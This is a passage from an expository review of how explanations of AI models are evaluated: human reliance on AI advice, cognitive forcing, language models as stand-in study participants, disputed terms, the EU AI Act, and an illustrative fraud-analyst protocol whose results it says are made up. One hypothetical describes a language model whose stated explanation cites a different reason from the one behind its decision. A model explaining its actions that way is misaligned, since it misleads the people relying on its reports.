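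Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because a comparison of accuracy would not have revealed it. But the group without AI had a c of about 1.16, so its members did not report many themes that were there. A shift towards zero from that starting point is not obviously harmful. A similar shift among a retailer's analysts would stop more fraud but also turn away more honest customers, and the retailer would have to weigh one effect against the other.

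### When people agree too little

Acceptance rates include cases where the analyst would have given the model's answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. This is another reason to record first answers, as the last section recommended for forward simulation.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and deceptive hotel reviews, and looked only at cases where the AI disagreed with the person. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates imply a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at judging the advice, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to take it.

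The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements. I estimate from these rates that people's final answers were right in about 52%, so they would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer. In at least two of the datasets, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less willing to change their answer.

Explanations did not clearly help people judge the AI's advice. Four of the ten datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the advice came with an explanation. Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in d′ or c across these conditions.

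### Reducing over-acceptance, and what it costs

Most attempts to reduce over-acceptance make people think before they can agree. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and its simplest form is asking for a decision before showing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-acceptance more than just showing explanations did. It helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition.

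Later results are more mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three kinds of forcing reduced the influence of AI recommendations on them. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition, who probably need help most.

Forcing can also reduce acceptance of good advice as well as bad, as it did among the veterinary radiologists. This looks more like a change in c than in d′. In the invented fraud example, a forcing step that lowered acceptance of good advice from .90 to .80 and of bad advice from .60 to .45 would prevent some mistakes, but it would make decisions worse overall whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. A study that reports only a fall in over-acceptance can't show whether forcing improves decisions overall.

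The type of question people answer before reviewing an AI's draft affects how much they over-accept its output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-acceptance the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both seemed ineffective or even harmful.

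In separate interviews, 12 people found the questions about changed steps more helpful, so choosing by user preference would have meant using the less effective design. Ghosh and colleagues also note that the most effective forcing designs in earlier work often frustrated people.

Another approach is to give people less of the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right, but did not significantly improve it when the model was wrong. Participants who got help with parts of the task but no suggested answer had less opportunity to copy a mistake, although their accuracy when the model was right was only 35.8%.

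Partial explanations had a similar drawback in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, a full explanation lets people check the answer quickly. This fits five other studies summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-acceptance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A fraud chart rarely allows a quick check, because six bars don't show whether the cardholder placed the order.

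Breaking a decision into visible steps can also help people catch misleading advice. According to *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), however, it adds mental effort, and people who make a mistake at one step may then reject good advice. Warnings are simpler to add, and in the simulated diagnosis task of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they reduced how much people adopted a biased AI's errors. The diseases were fictitious, so the result may not hold for professionals who already have views about a system.

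Berger and colleagues propose that an analyst decide without seeing the model's output. If the model agreed, the decision would stand. If not, a second analyst, who also hadn't seen the output, would make the final decision. In simulations with existing data, this procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, with a pooled advantage of 4.5 points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses came from a task on which unaided people barely did better than chance.

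The second opinion was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, which takes considerable professional time. The method also did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It is still a hard baseline for any explanation to beat. If two analysts without a chart make better decisions than one analyst with a chart, the retailer may be better off paying for the second analyst.

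A study also has to use the same procedure that people will use at work. If analysts decide before seeing the model's score in the experiment but see it immediately in their jobs, the experiment will probably underestimate how often they accept the model's mistakes. Researchers should not adjust for automation bias as they would for one person's habit of giving high ratings. When a chart leads analysts to approve fraudulent orders, the retailer loses money, and the estimate of the chart's effect should include that loss.

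## Whether language models can stand in for human participants

A surrogate participant is a language model or other program that answers a study's questions in place of a person. A surrogate could do the 60 hours of reviews in the main fraud experiment quickly and cheaply. If surrogates led to the same conclusions as people, a retailer could screen dozens of charts by computation, test the ones that pass on surrogates, and have its analysts test only the last two or three.

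The people researchers can recruit for human studies often don't represent the wider population. Longo and colleagues also hoped surrogates would fix this, and suggested adding "virtual participants" with many different backgrounds and preferences.

### Programs trained on the task

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built surrogates for human participants without language models. They trained an ordinary machine-learning model, which they call an agent, on what a participant would see, such as a case and its SHAP scores, along with the correct answers to the study's question, and then tested it on new cases. If an agent does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds no useful information, and there is little point in showing it to people.

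They compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's human results. For the other two, they recruited 80 crowd workers per task, 20 in each condition. Participants in one task judged whether raising a feature would raise a model's output, and those in the other judged whether a model's training data contained a particular error. Each cell of the table gives the agent's accuracy, then people's.

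| Task | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | 100%, 82% | – | 89%, 71% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | 100%, 69% | 65%, 41% | 60%, 49% |
| Detect faulty training data | 76%, 48% | 100%, 67% | 67%, 41% |

On every task, the explanation that helped the agents most also helped people most. But on the second task, people did slightly worse with SHAP than with no explanation. The difference wasn't significant, but some of them may have taken a positive SHAP score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, which isn't what it means. The agents gave no sign of this possible problem, because an agent learns how to use the scores from the right answers and doesn't start with such a misreading. Chen, Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out human biases. Their agents can show that an explanation contains the necessary information,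 but a human study is still needed to show whether people can use it.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the same approach to the main fraud experiment. The agents, like the analysts, did about equally well with all three explanation methods. This supports the approach only weakly because the samples were small.

### Repeating one study with language models

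Language models can answer a study's questions without special training. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to repeat an experiment by Celar and Byrne. The original participants saw an app's predictions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Each prediction came with a causal or counterfactual explanation. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output for new cases and rated their own confidence.

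For each of these three measures, the experiment tested whether familiarity mattered, whether the type of explanation mattered, and whether the two interacted. The two best language models matched the human result on six of these nine tests. The models did best on predictions and worst on confidence.

Six out of nine is not much better than chance. If each match were a coin toss, a model would get six or more about a quarter of the time, and these were the best of seven models. A match also required the averages to point the same way, so the true probability is probably a little lower. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues add that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

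### Five studies and 14 models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran a much broader test. They start from the purpose of an explanation and score it by how well it serves that purpose:

Score of an explanation = average of φ(outcome after someone uses the explanation)

The average covers the people and AI systems of interest, and φ measures whatever the explanation is supposed to improve. They chose five purposes and adapted one human study for each.

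| Purpose | What φ measures | What people did in the original study | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | The model's accuracy after retraining | 70 healthcare professionals adjusted a model's training data | .57 |
| Teaching | The person's accuracy afterwards | Lay people learned to judge blood alcohol levels | .71 |
| Calibrating reliance | The accuracy of the person and AI together | Participants judged incomes with an AI's help | .67 |
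| Recommending actions | Whether people follow the advice, times its benefit | Participants rated changes that would get them a loan | .51 |
| Engagement | How much people use the system | Participants rated their interest in a recommended film | .76 |

The fourth score multiplies the benefit of advice by the share of people who follow it, because good advice is useless if nobody follows it. If 30% of customers follow advice worth $200 to each of them, it scores $60. The study measured only people's willingness to follow the advice and treated the benefit as constant.

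Kenny and colleagues told each of 14 language models to act as a participant or user and collected many answers from it. They then ranked the explanations by each model's average results and, for four of the studies, measured the rank correlation between this ranking and the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation across models and studies was .65. GPT-5 mini had the highest, at .88, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, at .31.

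### When a surrogate keeps the human ranking

Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because language models can get the scores themselves badly wrong and still put explanations in the right order. They show that a model is certain to keep the human order of two explanations if:

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

Here h₁ and h₂ are people's average scores with the two explanations, and the errors e₁ and e₂ are the model's averages minus the human ones. The errors must differ by less than the human averages do.

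In the original teaching study, people got 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations and 59.0% after none, a gap of 4.6 points. The table shows what would happen with hypothetical errors.

| Error with counterfactuals | Error with no explanation | Model's two scores | Human order kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +20 | 83.6%, 79.0% | Yes |
| +17 | +20 | 80.6%, 79.0% | Yes |
| +14 | +20 | 77.6%, 79.0% | No |
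| +20 | +14 | 83.6%, 73.0% | Yes |

In the last row, the errors differ by 6 points, but the order is still correct because the errors widen the gap in the human results instead of closing it. So a model that violates the condition may still get the order right, but it is not guaranteed to.

For the same reason, a surrogate can be accurate overall and still mislead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. When the analysis used these labels in place of human ones, its estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

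The condition explains why surrogates sometimes work, but a retailer can't check it in advance, because measuring the human gap and the model's errors requires running the human study. At best, it can guess whether the gap is large. Kenny and colleagues found that, across 26 pairs of conditions, more models got the order right when the human difference was larger (a rank correlation of .54), although many of the pairs overlapped. In the fraud experiment, regret differed by 0.3 points between SHAP and TreeInterpreter, so a surrogate's errors on the two would have to agree to within 0.3 points to guarantee the correct ranking. Surrogates are therefore least reliable for choosing between similar charts, which is where a retailer would most want cheap help.

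### How far to trust the correlations

The studies of model improvement, teaching and reliance each compared only three conditions. Without ties, the rank correlation for three conditions can only be 1, .5, −.5 or −1, and a random order scores .5 or better half the time. The 14 models produced 42 rankings for these studies, and 39 correlated positively with the human ranking. Luck couldn't plausibly explain this result if the rankings were independent, but language models learn from similar text and may well share the same expectations. If all 14 had given the same random order in each study, the chance of positive correlations in all three studies would be one in eight.

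The models may also have found the right order mainly because the top-ranked conditions gave them more information, rather than because they behave like people. In the teaching task, the counterfactual condition gave them ten labelled examples, while the other two gave five. In the model-improvement task, the condition that ranked first among people combined the information from the other two. These conditions would tend to rank first for any program that makes good use of extra information, possibly including the trained agents.

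The published intervals account for variation in the models' answers but not in the human rankings, some of which could easily change if someone repeated the study. For example, the income task comes from the think-aloud experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, in which 13 people did about equally well on their own and with LIME. The human ranking puts working alone ahead of LIME, so a model that reverses that order gets a score of .5 instead of 1 because of a negligible difference.

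The loan result is the correlation between how small a change is and the model's stated willingness to make it, so it doesn't measure agreement with a human ranking. The original study found only a moderate relationship between the two among people. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the highest correlation at .76, may therefore resemble people less than a model with .50.

Models that matched people in one study also didn't always match them in another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly for teaching and reliance but scored −.5 for model improvement because they reversed two of the three pairs. Their intervals ran from −1 to about .5, so this reversal is uncertain. The measure was coarse. Each model had five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier, which Kenny and colleagues tested on 116 records. Of the 420 fourth attempts they examined, 40 beat the best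 accuracy so far, 19 of them by classifying one more record correctly.

A language model can also be too good at a task to be a useful surrogate. In the think-aloud experiment's other task, guessing professions, language models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. Kenny and colleagues reasonably moved the task to an appendix, but the average of .65 therefore leaves out a case in which the method ran into trouble.

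The same problem would affect forward simulation. In the earlier example of a fraud model that is right 90% of the time, analysts matched 74% of its outputs just by giving their own answers. If a language model took their place and was right 97% of the time, it would match 88% before seeing any chart. The problem will get worse as language models improve.

Collecting more answers from a surrogate doesn't solve these problems. With 300 answers, the models recovered on average about 97% of the comparisons in their own full results. Their rankings are therefore stable, but they can still differ from the human ranking.

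### Whether surrogates share human biases

Studies of explanations often need to measure bias. For example, if a retailer wants to know whether a chart makes analysts accept a model's mistakes, the language models that stand in for the analysts need to accept those mistakes about as often as the analysts would.

Language models show some well-known human biases. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models, much like people, are prone to anchoring in price negotiations, meaning that an early figure pulls later ones towards it. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) cites several large evaluations in which models reproduced people's overall patterns of anchoring and framing, where the wording of a choice changes the answer.

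Language models can reproduce a human bias on average more easily than they can reproduce when it gets stronger or weaker. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans showed the biases but mostly failed to match how mental load changed those biases. A model standing in for an analyst might therefore imitate typical behavior fairly well but poorly predict what the analyst does when facing a long queue of orders.

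Better reasoning can make a model behave less like a person. Better reasoning reduced anchoring in the price negotiations, and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites an experiment in which models that reasoned better came closer to the theoretical best result than to what people did. A retailer that used the most capable model to stand in for its analysts might therefore underestimate their mistakes.

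Surrogates can also pick up biases from research papers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave language models reports of human experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models copied the reported bias about as strongly whether the experiment had fewer than 50 participants or more than 10,000. If training on such papers has a similar effect, a surrogate might show automation bias because its training data included reports of it in people, and a researcher could mistake this for new evidence that people have the bias.

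Finding effects that people don't show is a more general problem. Hullman and colleagues summarise Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

If 20 out of 100 charts really help analysts, then at those rates 16 of the 20 and 66 of the other 80 would pass a surrogate study. Only about a fifth of the charts that passed would help, the same share as before the study. This is close to a worst case, because the two rates are the highest for any model and may not come from the same model. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect. Still, the risk of passing unhelpful charts is a serious concern for research on explanations, where the best experiments with fraud analysts found no clear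 benefit.

One likely cause is that language models' answers vary less than people's, which makes small differences look significant. The low variation also weakens the case for using virtual participants to make samples more representative. Asking one model 300 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than 300 people, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the differences between people. Telling the model to play different characters may not fix this, because Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models predict older and disadvantaged groups less accurately and describe a group more as outsiders see it than as its own members do.

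None of these experiments tested the biases that matter most for explanations, such as satisfaction with placebic text or overrating long words in a heat map. Some of those biases can't arise in a typical surrogate study. For example, Kenny and colleagues gave the models feature attributions as numbers in text, so the models had no colours to misread.

### Using surrogates alongside people

The researchers who build surrogates mostly recommend them as a supplement. Kenny and colleagues suggest using several models and varied prompts to compare candidate explanations with a no-explanation control, then possibly piloting the best candidates with people. They warn that relying on surrogates alone could favour explanations that work well for language models but badly for the people affected. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues expect surrogates to be most useful before a study with experts such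 as doctors, whose time is scarce, but accept that surrogates can't measure a doctor's real trust.

Hullman and colleagues explain why language models can't replace people in a study meant to confirm an effect. Researchers would have to show that the model hadn't seen similar material in training and that its errors wouldn't distort the result. To check the errors, they would need human answers to the same questions, unless they already knew what people would say. Researchers can use language models to decide what to test, or correct the models' answers with a smaller set of human ones.

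Surrogates can also help find faults in a study before anyone takes part. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with language models. Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew, and together reviewed 98 places where it had flagged details as missing, unclear or contradictory. A retailer could use a similar trial run to catch confusing instructions or a chart that gives away the answer. It wouldn't matter much whether the surrogates behaved like analysts, because the retailer would be checking the procedure.

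Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37% with language models as predictors, but the same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions. Still, given the evidence on surrogates, the larger figures are not a safe estimate of what people would gain. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than another model's, but the gap was about 4 points for the GPT-5 family, which is small enough that people might not show it.

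*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) finds that small changes in wording could make language models' answers diverge from people's, and recommends checking these surrogates against people for every new application. A retailer that has already run one study with its analysts could do this with little extra work by giving the surrogates the same orders and charts. It should check whether the surrogates accept the mistakes of the model being explained as often as the analysts did, and whether they rank the charts in the same order.

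## Why the disciplines involved have not settled on one protocol

To test a fraud chart from end to end, a retailer needs computer scientists to compare the chart with the model and psychologists to design the study with analysts. Philosophers also have views on what counts as understanding, and lawyers have views on what the law requires. Longo and colleagues, who come from several of these fields, give three reasons why joint work is hard. First, researchers struggle to keep up with the papers in their own discipline. The field has more than 18,000. Second, each discipline has its own established meanings for certain terms. Third, where a term has no common meaning, each discipline may invent its own.

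Stumpf and colleagues report three challenges that came out of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, whose 20 participants worked mainly on AI and human-computer interaction:

1. Deciding what to assess, when both technical rigour and people's needs matter.
2. Finding consistent and reliable ways to measure it.
3. Fitting the criteria and the measures to each use.

Making results comparable across studies conflicts to some extent with choosing measures that suit each group of users. If every study used the same measure, researchers could compare the results, but a measure that suits fraud analysts may be useless for nurses.

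### One word, several meanings

Timo Speith told the seminar that he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. Many of the names overlap. Sparsity, for example, is usually the number of features an explanation uses, but in the Clarity metric for bird classifiers it is the share of features left out. A fraud chart that shows 6 of 111 features has a sparsity of 6 by the first definition and 0.95 by the second. Showing fewer features lowers the first number and raises the second.

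"Consistency" is just as ambiguous. In *Unifying VXAI*, it means that a method gives the same explanation when rerun on the same input. Stumpf and colleagues list it as another word for stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. LIME could do badly under the first definition because it makes random copies of each order. A method with no randomness would automatically meet that definition but could still fail the second.

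Even people at the same seminar used "faithful" differently. Stumpf and colleagues treat "faithfulness" as another word for correctness, though they prefer "fidelity". Peter Clark, of the Allen Institute for AI, described explanations that argue for a conclusion without necessarily reflecting how the model reached it. He calls such an explanation faithful if the model's answers to questions confirm the explanation's facts and inferences. Suppose a language model declines an order because of the device type, but its explanation cites the mismatched address. If its answers also confirm that mismatched addresses suggest fraud, the explanation could be faithful in Clark's sense but not in Stumpf and colleagues' sense.

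The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in TS 6254, their joint specification on explainability. In a March 2025 draft, they counted as explanations both a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, and a "justification", which gives enough information to choose that decision, whether or not the system used that information. A functional test of correctness suits rationales but would wrongly fail many justifications.

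The disciplines disagree more deeply about what "understanding" means. Longo and colleagues describe three positions in philosophy: that only true explanations give understanding, that distorted or false ones can too, and that some parts of an explanation may be false but not all. They also mention functional understanding, which requires only knowing which inputs go with which outputs. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often use three levels instead: perceiving what a system did, comprehending why, and projecting what it will do next.

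These definitions give different results for the time-series experiment described earlier, in which some people predicted the simulated AI accurately but named the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. A computer scientist who measures understanding by forward simulation would conclude that these people understood the AI, while a philosopher who requires a true account would disagree. In human-factors terms, they could project what the AI would do without comprehending why.

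Stumpf and colleagues compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works. Similarly, a fraud analyst may only need to know how to use a model, while a developer who has to repair it needs to know how it works.

Some researchers consider it pointless to define such terms. Longo and colleagues want shared definitions, or at least want authors to state their own. A glossary would clear up the confusion over sparsity but would not settle the dispute about understanding, because people would still disagree about what a test should measure.

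### Different standards of evidence

Computer scientists usually support a new explanation method with a benchmark table. In the original comparison of RISE with LIME, for example, RISE had a slightly better deletion score. A psychologist would ask whether the difference matters to anyone who uses the heat maps. Careful experimenters calculate their sample size and register their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They measure attitudes with a validated scale, a questionnaire that earlier research has checked for reliability and for whether it measures what it should. A computer scientist could object that an experiment on one model and one dataset is weak evidence about a method in general.

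In the experiment by González and colleagues, which method won for the good model depended on whether they counted workers' early answers. Registering the analysis plan would have settled that choice before anyone saw the results.

Benchmark tables leave similar room for choice. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that researchers can adjust a metric's settings, deliberately or not, until they get the result they want. A computer scientist could prevent this by registering the replacement values for a deletion test, just as a psychologist registers which answers will count.

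Psychology can't supply a complete set of measures yet. According to Stumpf and colleagues, a frequently used trust questionnaire tends to measure things other than trust as well, and researchers have done little work on scales for how well people think they understand an AI system. Researchers often add the answers to comprehension questions into a single score, but Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing each question separately because some are harder than others. Nava Tintarev told the seminar that few researchers have replicated studies of explanations. Human studies in this field also often fall short of psychology's standards, as Peters and Carman found for sample sizes.

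### Time, money and access to experts

Suppose a team finishes a new explanation method ten weeks before a conference deadline. It can compute deletion scores in the last few days and repeat them if it finds a mistake. A study with fraud analysts would need ethics approval, an agreement with a retailer, a pilot and perhaps 60 hours of the analysts' time. A mistake in the instructions could mean starting again with new participants, which the retailer might not have. The team would probably miss the deadline. Most papers on explanation methods contain no human study, so the team has little reason to think reviewers will insist on one.

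Experts are hard to find even for a team with plenty of time. The Dagstuhl participants, planning a study of hiring software, thought crowd workers could play job applicants but doubted that these workers could convincingly play hiring managers. The plan compared six designs, with different people seeing each one. With 30 people per design, about as many as in each group of the husky and wolf experiment, the study would need 180 hiring managers.

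Longo and colleagues suggest that funders offer grants and awards for joint projects. The money would help pay for recruitment and analysts, but it would do less to ease the deadlines unless conferences also gave more credit for slower work.

### What a reporting template can and cannot fix

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a less demanding remedy in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. They examined 11 surveys of metrics and found that papers often omit what property a metric measures, where its results are valid or whether usable code exists. Their XAI Evaluation Card is a 12-field form that authors would fill in when they introduce a metric. It resembles the model cards that developers publish to describe an AI model's performance and intended uses. The table summarises their example for the deletion metric.

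| Field | Entry for deletion |
|---|---|
| Metric name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target properties | Correctness, judged by whether the model needs the top-ranked features to stay confident |
| Grounding level | Functionally grounded |
| Evaluation context | Explanations of single outputs, for images or text |
| Assumptions | Removing important features worsens the model's performance, and the replacement values are sensible |
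| Implementation available? | Yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | Scores depend heavily on the replacement value, and each input requires several runs of the model |
| Gaming risk | A method could select features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure cases | If features are correlated, the model may fall back on one that is still there |
| Relationship to other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness, and often used with insertion |
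| Disagreement handling | Prefer deletion to insertion when the aim is to find features the model can't do without |
| Limitations | May measure how well the model copes with missing data, so don't use it alone |

The grounding field could stop authors from claiming that an explanation helps people when they have tested it only by computation. A retailer would learn from the fields on gaming and failure about problems that it might otherwise discover only in later papers. The disagreement field requires authors to connect a metric to a purpose, a choice that any tester has to make because correctness metrics conflict.

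However, the card has no field for whether a high or low score is better, and the filled-in example reverses the two. Under gaming risk, Gipiškis and Kurasova describe a method that earns a "high" score by lowering the model's confidence, which would be a low score by the usual definition. The entry on failure cases contains the same reversal. A reader who relied on the example would choose the worse chart for the invented fraud order, the one that ranked the new payment card first.

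The card also describes a metric in general, not how a team used it in a particular study. The example lists zeros, average values and blurring as possible replacements, so two teams could cite the same card, use different replacements and get different rankings. A team using an existing metric wouldn't have to fill in a card. The validation field covers a metric's correlation with other metrics but not its ability to predict anything about people, which is poor for deletion.

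Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card can't settle which properties matter or whether "faithfulness" in one paper is the same as "fidelity" in another. They suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to conferences' existing reproducibility checklists. Language models could draft the factual fields and leave the judgements to the authors. The paper reports no trial of the card, so it is unclear whether authors would candidly explain in the gaming field how to cheat on their own metric.

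### What official texts require

ISO/IEC published the most relevant technical document, TS 6254, in September 2025. Its stated purpose is to describe approaches to explainability and give guidance on where they apply, not to set a test that every explanation must pass. A short clause covers how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations. In the March 2025 draft, an annex covered confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, which are close to the problems that worried Herman, but the annex is labelled "informative", so it imposes no requirements.

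The EU's AI Act is binding law, and three of its articles directly concern explanations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed two of them.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | The same dates |
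| 86 | An explanation for people significantly affected by certain decisions | 2 August 2026 |

The December 2027 date covers systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and the August 2028 date covers products such as medical devices. The Act's credit scoring entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so these rules would probably not cover the retailer's model, but they would cover a bank's loan model.

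The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, so a borrower who is refused a loan can in principle already ask the bank for a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain how much anyone can do with the right before then.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the subject of human bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, because a loan officer might describe automation bias perfectly and still accept most of a model's mistakes. The article doesn't specify whether a company should test what overseers know about the bias or the decisions they make. *Automation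 bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

None of the three articles prescribes a test of explanations. More detail may come from harmonised standards, which set out how companies can comply. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the standards in July as still to come, and their lateness was one reason for the postponement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. A bank might therefore have to show in December 2027 that its staff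 can interpret a model's output, without having an official test to use.

### The case against a single standard

Seth and Sankarapu argue that the field needs standardised metrics, partly because regulators can't enforce transparency if nobody knows how to measure it. The main argument against a single standard is that explanations serve different purposes and users. The Dagstuhl participants found that the relevant measures depend on an explanation's purpose, as the table shows.

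| Purpose | Most relevant measures | Less relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | The model's performance after changes made with and without explanations | End users' satisfaction |
| Auditing a model | The auditor's understanding and trust, and the explanations' correctness, stability and coverage | How well people and the AI perform together, and reliance |
| Supporting decisions | Correct decisions and appropriate reliance | Ability to predict the AI |

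Suppose a retailer used one fraud chart for all three purposes. An auditor might learn from the chart that the model relies on device type, while analysts make the same decisions with or without it. The chart would then fail a standard that required better decisions, even though it had served the auditor well. If the standard required only correctness, the chart would be approved for analysts who might gain nothing from it.

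The table is open to dispute. The auditor's trust is a doubtful measure, since people often trust explanations that have little to do with the model, and part of an auditor's job is to resist doing so. The participants also warn that explanations can't settle some audit questions. For example, an auditor judging whether a loan model is fair would like to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody can observe.

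Different purposes are a good reason to reject a single list of measures with one pass mark, but a weaker reason to reject common definitions, test order and reporting rules. Medical researchers measure blood pressure in one trial and survival in another, but they can still assign patients at random and register their plans in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu also want metrics that suit each use and separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A retailer and a hospital could follow the same protocol if each began by stating who the explanation was for and what it should help them do.

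## A worked protocol, from stated purpose to deployment decision

The following study is an illustration with made-up results. A large retailer with 300 fraud analysts uses a random forest to score orders, and the analysts review those that score between 500 and 617, as in the main fraud experiment. Four explanation methods, A to D, could each supply a six-bar chart for the analysts' screens. The retailer draws all four charts in the same style so that colour and layout don't favour any method.

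### What to fix in advance

Before anyone computes a metric, the retailer registers four decisions:

- Purpose: to help analysts make better decisions about orders under review.
- Users: the analysts, with the score and order details they normally see.
- Main outcome: percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.
- Smallest useful effect: a 2-point fall in regret, with decisions taking no more than 10 seconds longer.

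The retailer can use the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues set for the main fraud experiment after studying the data and consulting the analysts. An approved fraud costs three times the order's value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. A wrongly declined order costs 0.8 times its value, which allows for the chance that the customer pays another way or never comes back. An approved legitimate order earns four times its value, including the customer's later purchases.

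Suppose analysts review 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400, or $34,000. If the analysts approve 8 frauds and decline 10 good orders, they lose $2,400 on the frauds and $800 on the good orders, so regret is $3,200/$34,000, or 9.4%. Reducing regret by 2 points would save $680, about as much as catching two more frauds.

The smallest useful effect determines how large a study has to be, so setting it too high can leave the study too small to detect effects that matter. In the earlier fraud experiment, Jesus and colleagues planned to detect differences of 15 points in accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points over the score alone. A gain of that size might well matter to a retailer, but a study planned around 15 points could easily miss it.

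The retailer then sets a rule for each stage:

| Stage | Input | Pass rule | Bias controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional screen | All four charts for 2,000 past orders | The chart's claim holds for at least 70% of orders | People's liking for plausible charts |
| Reading check | Surviving charts, 20 analysts for each | At least 16 of the 20 answer five of six questions correctly | Misreading of the display |
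| Predicting the model | Surviving charts and a no-explanation control, 63 analysts for each | A gain on orders where analysts disagree with the model, with 10 points not ruled out | Belief bias and leakage |
| Real task | The best chart, a placebo chart and a no-explanation control, 50 analysts | A fall in regret, with 2 points not ruled out, and at most 10 extra seconds | Automation bias and placebo effects |

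### Screening the charts by computation

A functional test needs a claim to check, so the retailer first writes the chart's caption: "Without the features in red, this order would probably have been approved automatically." For each order, a program resets the red features to ordinary values and records whether the score falls below 500, the cutoff for automatic approval. The retailer takes "probably" to mean at least 70% of orders. No established threshold exists, but this one follows from the caption analysts will see.

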